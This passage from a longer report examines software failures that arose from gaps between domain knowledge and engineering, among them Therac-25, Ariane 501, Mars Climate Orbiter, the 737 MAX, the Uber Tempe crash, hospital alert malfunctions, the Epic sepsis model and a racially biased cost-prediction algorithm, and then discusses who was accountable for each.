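AECL's engineers believed the same. They spent a day testing the Tyler machine, failed to reproduce the fault, and said that it could not overdose a patient. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, they also said they knew of no other overdoses. Yet nine months earlier, a physicist in Marietta, Georgia, had asked AECL whether the machine could fire in electron mode without spreading the beam, and AECL had told him it couldn't. A clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, had reported a suspected overdose in July 1985. A hospital in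 Yakima, Washington, had written in January 1986 about a patient's burns, and AECL had replied that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused them. AECL was in a position to see that several hospitals had each seen one strange injury, but it had no procedure for following up such reports.

The Tyler hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. They had to type quickly, as someone does after entering hundreds of prescriptions. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce the fault the next day until Hager explained this. The operator knew the keystrokes, Hager could measure the dose, and AECL could read the code, so a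 full explanation needed all three.

At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students arrived. He traced this to the students' odd ways of editing prescriptions and found the same bug as in the Therac-25. On the Therac-20 it was only a nuisance, because hardware circuits stopped the beam from coming on.

In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November, but AECL didn't install it. After the sixth overdose, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe and demanded a hardware interlock. Leveson and Turner report that AECL, the hospitals and the regulators agreed on a list of changes at a one-day meeting in March 1987, although AECL refused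 to show the hospitals its source code. The final plan included the turntable device and a circuit to cut the beam after one pulse if the radiation was too high.

Leveson and Turner conclude that users found the problems and forced the manufacturer to respond, and that users need enough information to do this. They also quote a proposal from J. A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute for an independent panel to analyse each new type of accelerator before hospitals use it. Rawlinson proposed this because few hospital physicists had the time or resources to assess a whole design themselves.

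### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to software the project had reused from Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the guidance unit, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One routine aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight to allow a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last seconds. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

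The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be at most 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded the limit. The guidance computer then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup computer, running identical software, had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer read the guidance unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

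Engineers had considered this kind of error. They identified seven variables that might exceed their limits, but protected only four because the project wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4.

Anyone who compared the limit with Ariane 5's planned trajectory could have found the mistake. But the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the guidance unit's requirements and specification, and the supplier built what the specification described. The board found no sign that anyone had used the trajectory to analyse the unprotected variables. The source code did not explain why those variables were left unprotected, and the volume of project documents obscured the reasoning from outside reviewers.

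Partners at several contractual levels helped decide which variables to protect, so they had all agreed to an unchecked assumption. This was not a case of each party thinking the other was in charge.

Tests could also have exposed the fault. The supplier could have fed the unit simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight, but the specification didn't require it. The project team had planned to include the real unit in simulations of the whole rocket, but in 1992 they decided to use a software stand-in, partly because they regarded the unit as already qualified. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the guidance software with the actual trajectory, which supports the board's conclusion that a realistic test would have caught the fault.

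The board made 14 recommendations. It wanted specifications and tests to include trajectory data, and a review to identify every implicit assumption in the code about its input values. It asked for reviews to include outsiders and to examine the substance of arguments instead of confirming that someone had verified the work. It also called for "clear cut authority and responsibility" among the partners.

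### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter as it arrived at Mars on 23 September 1999. Lockheed Martin had built the spacecraft and monitored it from Denver, while navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California worked out its course.

Mars Climate Orbiter used spinning wheels to control its orientation and periodically fired small thrusters to slow the wheels down. Each firing pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Ground software calculated the effect and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The file's specification required newton-seconds, but the software used pound-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999).

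Here the software didn't meet a correct specification. The navigators assumed it did, and the board found no evidence of an end-to-end test that would have revealed the mismatch. A NASA (2009) retrospective adds that neither the programmers nor the testers had used the interface specification properly.

The error mattered more because the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The spacecraft had its solar panel on one side, so sunlight pushed on it unevenly and the wheels had to compensate. The original plan was to flip the spacecraft daily to cancel this out. Engineers later decided the flip was unnecessary, but nobody told the navigators.

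Formatting errors made the files unusable for the first four months of the flight. The navigators started using them in April 1999 and noticed within about a week that something was wrong with the figures. They couldn't tell how large the error was, because their tracking measured movement along the line between Earth and the spacecraft, and the thrusters pushed mostly across it. The spacecraft was also calculating the effect of each firing itself, in the correct units, and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. An early comparison of those results with the tracking data might have exposed the mistake.

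Several things kept the navigators from getting an answer to their concerns. They had joined shortly before launch and had taken no part in the design reviews. One navigator and a team leader handled the orbiter, in an organisation running three missions at once. The navigators raised the discrepancies informally and by email instead of through the project's formal system for reporting anomalies, and some people on the project didn't know what that system was for.

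The planned closest approach was 226 km, but by the final week the navigators estimated it at between 150 and 170 km. An hour before arrival, their estimate was as low as 110 km. The spacecraft could survive at 80 km. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit, but had not prepared for one and didn't attempt it. The later reconstruction put the actual closest approach at 57 km.

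Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the unit error was found two days later. The same conversation in April would probably have saved the mission, although people search more carefully after losing a spacecraft.

The board wrote its recommendations for the Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land three weeks later. Besides a check of the units, it recommended more face-to-face contact, perhaps by seating a navigator with the spacecraft's guidance engineers, and a 15-minute meeting for the whole team each morning. Anyone with a concern was to take it as far up or across the organisation as necessary and stay involved until the project formally closed it. This would have given the navigators someone who was obliged to answer them, which they had lacked.

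### Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a function in the flight control software that pushes the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated nose-down commands as the first two safety issues to fix.

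Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then modified it for flight at low speed with the nose high. This turned a fairly benign system into a "much more aggressive" one, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up this panel with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The report's covering letter raises, but does not answer, the question of whether poor communication contributed to the failure to address the consequences of the change.

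The panel was more definite about the certification documents, which it found did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function", according to Reuters. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) says the panel also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and had too limited a role, to assess Boeing's proposed certification work properly. Boeing employees did part of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the panel cited "undue pressures" on them.

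The certification rules also contributed. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA requires a new assessment only of the changed parts and the areas they affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for separate changes. But the review also found that the process did not deal adequately with the combined effects of changes, or with how people would respond to them.

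The US House Transportation Committee's investigation was harsher about Boeing's motives. Its *Final Committee Report* covers "Fragmented Oversight of MCAS", what the committee calls a plan to downplay the function, and Boeing's rejection of an MCAS indicator light. If a company benefits from keeping reviewers' attention off a change, a better communication channel alone will not solve the problem.

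Boeing's safety assessment also wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended MCAS activation and correct it. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reports that the company checked this in a simulator with highly trained test pilots, but gave them only one alert. A failed sensor sets off several at once. In the Indonesian crash, the control columns shook to warn of a stall while other alerts warned of unreliable speed and altitude readings. "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator," Dana Schulze of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, told reporters, according to The Daily Herald. Schulze added that years of research had shown competing alarms can keep pilots from responding as designers intend.

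Boeing consulted domain experts, but had them test a simpler emergency than the one airline pilots would face. The FAA's guidance allowed this. The NTSB found that the guidance let manufacturers assume how pilots would respond, but didn't give clear direction on multiple alerts.

The NTSB issued seven recommendations, including better methods for checking such assumptions. The international panel's members wanted the FAA to evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, with its crew and maintenance staff as part of the system, and to update its guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to failures. They also wanted designs that rely less on pilots to rescue the aircraft.

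### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the NTSB's findings. It did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it kept changing her label, for instance between "vehicle" and "other". *Blind Spot*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software discarded its record of her movement each time the label changed, so it did not predict that she would enter the car's path. The system recognised an emergency only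 1.2 seconds before impact.

The car was then travelling at 40 miles per hour, a speed at which it would cover about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds but only 21 metres in 1.2 seconds, roughly the distance a car needs to stop on a dry road. Even with 1.2 seconds left, it didn't brake hard. Because the system's emergency braking and steering behaved erratically, Uber's developers had disabled them, and the Volvo's built-in automatic braking was also off. The car began to slow gently and alerted the driver about a fifth of a second before impact.

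The perception system's labels were unstable, which engineers can expect of a learned classifier. The damage came from the surrounding software, which treated each new label as a new object. A test of the classifier alone might have shown a tolerable error rate without revealing this fault.

Preventing a crash therefore depended on the safety driver, who was watching a video on a mobile device. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But Uber had created the conditions for that failure. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber later acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the drivers' job was, according to Streetsblog USA.

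Uber's engineers knew that the car would not brake hard in an emergency. Drivers know that people cross roads away from crossings, and pedestrians had crossed at this spot before. Nobody at Uber was responsible for putting these facts together and asking whether one person could stay alert enough, night after night, to make up for the car's limited braking. The driver resembles the clinician in the liability sink described earlier, although an attentive driver might well have stopped in time.

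Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB asked the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require safety self-assessments from companies that test self-driving cars on public roads. NHTSA (2020) replied in March.

### The cases compared

| Case | What the domain side knew | What the software side knew | The unchecked assumption | Main remedies proposed |
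|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Practised operators edit entries within seconds; patients had unexplained burns | Software had replaced hardware interlocks; several hospitals had reported injuries or asked questions | The machine cannot overdose a patient | Independent hardware interlock; follow-up of every report |
| Ariane 501 | The new rocket's trajectory | Three variables had no protection against large values | Horizontal velocity stays within a safe range | Trajectory data in specifications and tests; a review of implicit assumptions |
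| Mars Climate Orbiter | Tracking data did not fit the thruster figures | The thrusters fired far more often than first planned | The thruster file is in metric units | Audits of units; face-to-face contact; formal closure of concerns |
| 737 MAX | Several alarms at once can disrupt pilots' responses | MCAS had become more aggressive and relied on one sensor | Pilots will recognise and correct a malfunction | Evaluation of the whole aircraft; tests with realistic alerts |
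| Tempe | Pedestrians cross away from crossings | Emergency braking was off | The safety driver will be watching | Safety self-assessments for road tests |

Better communication would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. The hospital physicists and the Mars navigators had noticed a problem and asked about it, so they mainly needed the other side to investigate. The Ariane partners did talk but agreed on the wrong thing, so they needed a test that didn't depend on their agreement.

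The Therac-20's interlocks worked even though nobody knew about the bug, which is an advantage over any method that relies on finding the false assumption first. For a sepsis alert, the nearest equivalent may be to keep the nurses' regular observation rounds, which can identify a sick patient no matter what has gone wrong with the model.

### How common such errors are

Five disasters can't show how often software fails because of something its programmers didn't know about the world. The closest thing to a base rate comes from the software researcher Robyn Lutz, who in 1993 analysed the errors testers had found in the software of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Colyer, 2017) recounts that Lutz classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant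 or catastrophic.

Lutz found that these 209 errors came most often from written requirements that differed from what the system needed to work, or from programmers misunderstanding how their software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. Leveson and Turner similarly attribute most computer-related accidents to faulty requirements, such as omissions or environmental conditions that the software mishandled. They consider the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors.

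The study is valuable because Lutz didn't start from a disaster. Testers found all 209 errors before launch, so the counts also show that an organisation can catch many dangerous misunderstandings. But both projects belonged to one agency with unusually thorough testing, and the counts leave out any errors that testing missed. They also don't show how many errors arose because one person lacked knowledge that another had, since some may have involved things that nobody knew.

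A later study suggests that this last group matters. Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* examines seven spacecraft whose software requirements changed because of problems after launch. Lutz and Mikulski were surprised to find that the original requirements had rarely been wrong. Most changes dealt with rare events or made up for failing hardware. Better handoffs during development would not have prevented many of those problems, though someone still had to notice and report them.

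### The limits of accident inquiries

An inquiry can firmly establish how an accident happened. Hager could produce the Therac-25 fault on demand, and the Ariane investigators reproduced the rocket's failure in simulation. It is much harder for an inquiry to establish how likely the accident was, or whether the proposed remedy would prevent others.

Hindsight is one reason. Ariane's unprotected velocity variable looks like an obvious thing to check after the explosion, but before the flight it was one item in a programme whose reviews had, in the board's words, successfully handled "literally thousands of problems and potential failures". Similarly, the navigators' colleagues had to pick out the email that mattered from all the others, without knowing what an investigator knows.

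The cause investigators name also depends on where they stop. NASA's rules defined the root cause as the first act or omission that the organisation could have controlled systematically, so the board named the failure to use metric units. Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, had already said that "the problem here was not the error" but the failure of the agency's checks to detect it, in a statement reproduced in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the board's suggests an audit of units, while Weiler's suggests a reorganisation.

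Investigators work within limits of time, access and mandate. The Ariane board reported after five weeks. The first Mars report concentrated on lessons that might save the next lander. The FAA chartered the international panel that reviewed the agency's certification work on the 737 MAX, and some of the panel's members came from the FAA, although none had worked on that certification. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so the account of AECL's software development is partly inference.

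Disasters are also a biased sample, because successful launches don't lead to boards of inquiry and lesser failures may never reach an investigator. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study from the 1980s that found the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

Above all, the inquiries include no count of projects that split responsibility and succeeded. Every airliner depends on knowledge divided among manufacturers, regulators, pilots and mechanics, and the 737 MAX panel put the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The division of knowledge that contributed to two crashes was also present on millions of safe flights. Researchers can't tell whether a feature such as an unanswered email raises the risk unless they know how often it occurs in successful projects.

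For the same reason, inquiries seldom show whether their recommendations work. NASA also lost the Mars Polar Lander, on 3 December 1999, just over three weeks after the board published its advice for protecting that spacecraft. The likely cause was different and NASA had little time to act, so the loss is almost no evidence of whether the advice was good.

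## Hospital software failures reconstructed afterwards

Accident inquiries start from an obvious event, but hospital software can fail for years without causing one, because an alert that never appears leaves nothing on the screen for staff to notice. Researchers have used traces of such failures in hospitals' stored data to work out what went wrong. Of the systems described here, a set of reminders at a Boston hospital followed rules written by people, while a sepsis alert and a tool for choosing patients for extra care relied on models trained on data from past patients.

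### The reminders at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, commonly makes the thyroid gland underactive, so Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wanted patients on the drug to have a thyroid test every year. Its in-house record system reminded doctors to order the test for anyone who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

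In February 2013, the researcher Adam Wright was demonstrating this feature on some test patients who should have triggered the reminder, and nothing happened. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the fault back more than three years:

- **November 2009.** The record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. The reminder's rule still looked for 40.
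- **The first year.** The change had no visible effect. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, and new patients didn't qualify for a reminder until they had taken it for a year.
- **From late 2010.** Reminders slowly became rarer as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code took their place.
- **February 2013.** The day after the demonstration, the hospital corrected the rule to recognise both codes.

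The team estimated the shortfall by extending the trend from the periods when the rule worked. The rule should have produced about 33,293 reminders during the fault, but it produced 23,519, or 29% fewer. One patient can trigger the same reminder several times, so the number of patients affected was probably smaller than the number of missing reminders. The team did not measure how many of these patients missed a test or became ill.

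In Jackson's terms, the rule met its specification but relied on a false domain assumption, that amiodarone had the code 40. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether it was safe to change the code while other parts of the system depended on it. Whoever changed the code needed a list of the rules that used it, and the people who maintained the rules needed advance notice of the change. Changing the code and maintaining the rules were both technical jobs, so this handoff was within engineering. Doctors could have caught the fault later by noticing that the reminders had stopped, but a doctor who needs a reminder is unlikely to notice when it is missing.

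Wright's team then graphed the daily counts for all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. The paper describes four malfunctions in all.

| Reminder | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | New drug code | 9,774 missing | Over three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Stray conditions in the rule | 176,708 missing | 850 days |
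| Many reminders at once | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra | A few days |
| Drugs to prevent blood clots in heart disease | Fault in a separate drug-classification service | 69,592 extra | 19 days |

The lead reminder stopped because somebody had added conditions about the patient's sex and smoking status to a rule for two-year-olds and left the values blank, which made the rule false for every child. The hospital required its engineers to log each change to a rule, but the log had no entry for this one since 2006. A bug had also made the system's automatic record of edits unreliable, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had contained. They never learned why the conditions were there, but their best guess is that an engineer meant to edit a different rule.

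Users quickly reported malfunctions that produced extra alerts. After the upgrade, for example, the system recommended a mammogram and a cholesterol test for a healthy two-month-old boy. Missing alerts prompted far fewer reports. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users often knew about malfunctions when the software's developers and the hospital's patient safety leaders did not. Complaints from the wards evidently did not always reach someone who could act on them.

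To see whether other hospitals had similar problems, the team surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for health software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. The most common causes were upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, each named by 18 respondents. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only nine had found any through ongoing tests. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident. The survey is good evidence that malfunctions were not limited to Brigham, but it can't be used to estimate a national rate. The respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, and people with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to answer.

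*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, again including changed codes and upgrades. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) added nine cases that involved how a patient takes a drug. A common cause was that somebody had included routes by which a drug doesn't reach the rest of the body, as with some creams.

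The 2016 paper recommends telling every alert team about code changes, testing old rules as well as new ones after any change, and monitoring how often alerts fire. Monitoring would easily have caught the failure of the lead reminder, whose count fell to zero, but it might have missed the amiodarone failure because that count fell gradually over years. The paper also proposes software that shows which rules use a code before anyone changes it. This would be a more reliable remedy for the amiodarone fault because it doesn't require one group to remember to tell another.

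### The Epic Sepsis Model

By 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic Systems' electronic record software. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. About 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model when a University of Michigan team published what it described as the first independent test, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

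Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%. The team counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. At that setting, the model:

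- flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, of which only 12% involved sepsis;
- missed 1,709 of the 2,552 septic patients, or 67%;
- flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in good time.

Only those 183 patients could have benefited from the model, because doctors had already treated the other septic patients it flagged. To find each of the 183, staff would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 hospital stays.

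The Michigan team also measured the model's *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The team found 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Much of this gap came from different ideas of what the model should predict. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and removed scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the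 one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

The original model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could therefore raise the patient's score, and the model would appear to have predicted what the doctor already believed. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that, in a later test, the model did no better than a coin toss when it was given only data from before septic patients received treatments or medical tests. An engineer could have met a specification to "predict the recorded diagnosis" with such a model, but the requirement was to warn staff about patients whose sepsis they had not yet recognised.

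Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in part in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It also said that hospitals had to tune the model before use, that the model was meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that it would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

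With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of septic patients. Raising the threshold could not have improved the AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. Local tuning might have helped more, but the study did not test a tuned version.

Epic said in its statement that "each health system needs to set thresholds" for each type of user. To do that well, a hospital has to test the model on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether the model worked well enough at a particular hospital to be switched on. Epic could not know this for every customer, and nurses and doctors could not work it out from experience because they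 encounter alerts one patient at a time, as *Augmentation or erosion?* observes. The Michigan researchers also complained that vendors' performance documents were confidential, although Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model.

The Epic sepsis model's performance varied between hospitals, so a good result at one would not have shown that it would work well at another. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

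In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on data from their own past patients. The 2026 study tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of septic patients in each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
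|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic visits excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, although its AUC was generally below those reported for models such as Duke University's Sepsis Watch. Local testing still matters because if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients, and staff would have seen no sign of this on the screen.

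The last row of the table reflects a domain assumption. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. Whether the model can help such patients depends on how quickly the hospital draws blood and runs the test. The hospital's nurses and laboratory staff know how long this takes, but Epic's engineers do not.

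The new version's measured accuracy depends on how it is evaluated. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers judged the model once per hospital stay. When they judged every score separately, the AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. The whole-stay figure is useful for deciding which patients to put on a watchlist, while the figure for separate scores is closer to what a nurse would experience if every high score set off an alert. A hospital can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for several hours, but Wong and colleagues found in the 2026 study that most of the remaining alerts were still false.

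Publishing the original model's weaknesses did not quickly end its use. More than 100 organisations still used it in August 2025, by Epic's count. The University of Michigan relied on it for live alerts until it adopted the new version in late 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their findings. Continued use isn't necessarily negligent, since the old version's AUC reached 0.84 at the best of the four sites in the 2026 study, and a weak alert may be better than none. But somebody has to decide whether to keep using the model and revisit that decision, and publishing a study does not assign anyone that responsibility.

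### The algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who needs them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The health services company Optum sold it, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*.

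The algorithm took a year of a patient's insurance data and predicted how much the patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. At the academic hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for the programme. The hospital referred others above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers had scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm predicted cost accurately for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic enrolment, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

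Both findings can be true because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of doctors and discrimination. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' need for care. An engineer who checked the predictions against later bills, even separately for each race, would have found almost nothing wrong.

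Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect by simulating a fairer selection. Starting at the cutoff for automatic enrolment, they replaced healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No model would produce that exact result, because the simulation used each patient's race and actual illnesses. The researchers therefore also trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted, and compared the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

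| The model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs covered | Share of all active chronic conditions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. It also lowered the group's share of spending. The programme aimed partly to save money, so predicting cost had some justification. Choosing between the rows requires deciding what the programme is for, which can't be settled by a statistical test.

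Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Picking the patients the illness model ranked sickest at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. The process included human review, but the doctors reviewed patients individually and could not see that the scores were too low for a whole group.

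Nobody was responsible for deciding whether cost was an acceptable stand-in for need. The manufacturer designed the algorithm to predict cost, and hospitals used its scores to find patients who needed help. The choice looked safe because it was common in the industry, where the Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Yet health researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally sick. Someone who knew both this and what the algorithm predicted could have foreseen, before any patient was scored, that it would underestimate Black patients' needs.

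Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same data and training method, so the repair needed little new engineering once the researchers and the company combined their knowledge. The researchers continued the work unpaid to help get the improvements into a future version. The 84% was calculated from stored data, so it reflects which patients would score highly under the new target, not whether more Black patients received help.

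### What stored data leave out

None of these studies measured how much the software's failures harmed patients. A missing reminder may not lead to a missed test, and a missed test may not lead to illness. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study reports how many patients died, but its design could not show whether the model affected deaths. It also could not have counted the worst failures, in which nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, because it counted patients as having sepsis only if a clinician had eventually ordered a culture and antibiotics.

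The records also document the software better than the people involved. Brigham's data show when the drug code changed, but not whether anyone considered telling the people who maintained the rules. The Epic studies include no minutes from the meetings where hospitals decided to switch the model on. The claim that nobody was responsible for a decision is therefore partly an inference from the fact that nobody made it well.

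Researchers could study these failures because they had unusual access. Wright's team could read the source code and interview the developers, and Obermeyer's had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target. Most hospitals cannot examine a vendor's product so closely, and the failures they miss may differ from these. The same few cases also recur across papers. El Arab and colleagues, who cite the Michigan study themselves, warn that a theme can seem well established because many reviews draw on the same sources.

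Like the accident inquiries, these studies have no comparison group, such as hospitals that had named an owner for each decision. Brigham's reminders failed even though it had a team for managing its rules and a procedure for recording changes.

### Missing duties and neglected ones

Obermeyer later said of the cost algorithm that "no one caught it", including the manufacturer, hospitals, doctors and patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026), a perspective article that covers both the Epic model and the cost algorithm, describes an "accountability vacuum", in which organisations do not clearly assign duties or do not consistently carry them out. This vacuum can exist even where the law applies, because the article separates legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory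 oversight, and a case can have a gap in one of these but not the others.

Massachusetts law required lead tests for young children whether or not a Brigham reminder appeared, and a doctor who prescribed amiodarone presumably still had to watch for thyroid trouble without one. The gaps were in how the hospital managed its software, and they differed between the two cases. An engineer had a clear duty to log changes to the lead rule, and somebody neglected it. In the amiodarone case, there is no sign that anyone was responsible for checking which rules used a code before it changed.

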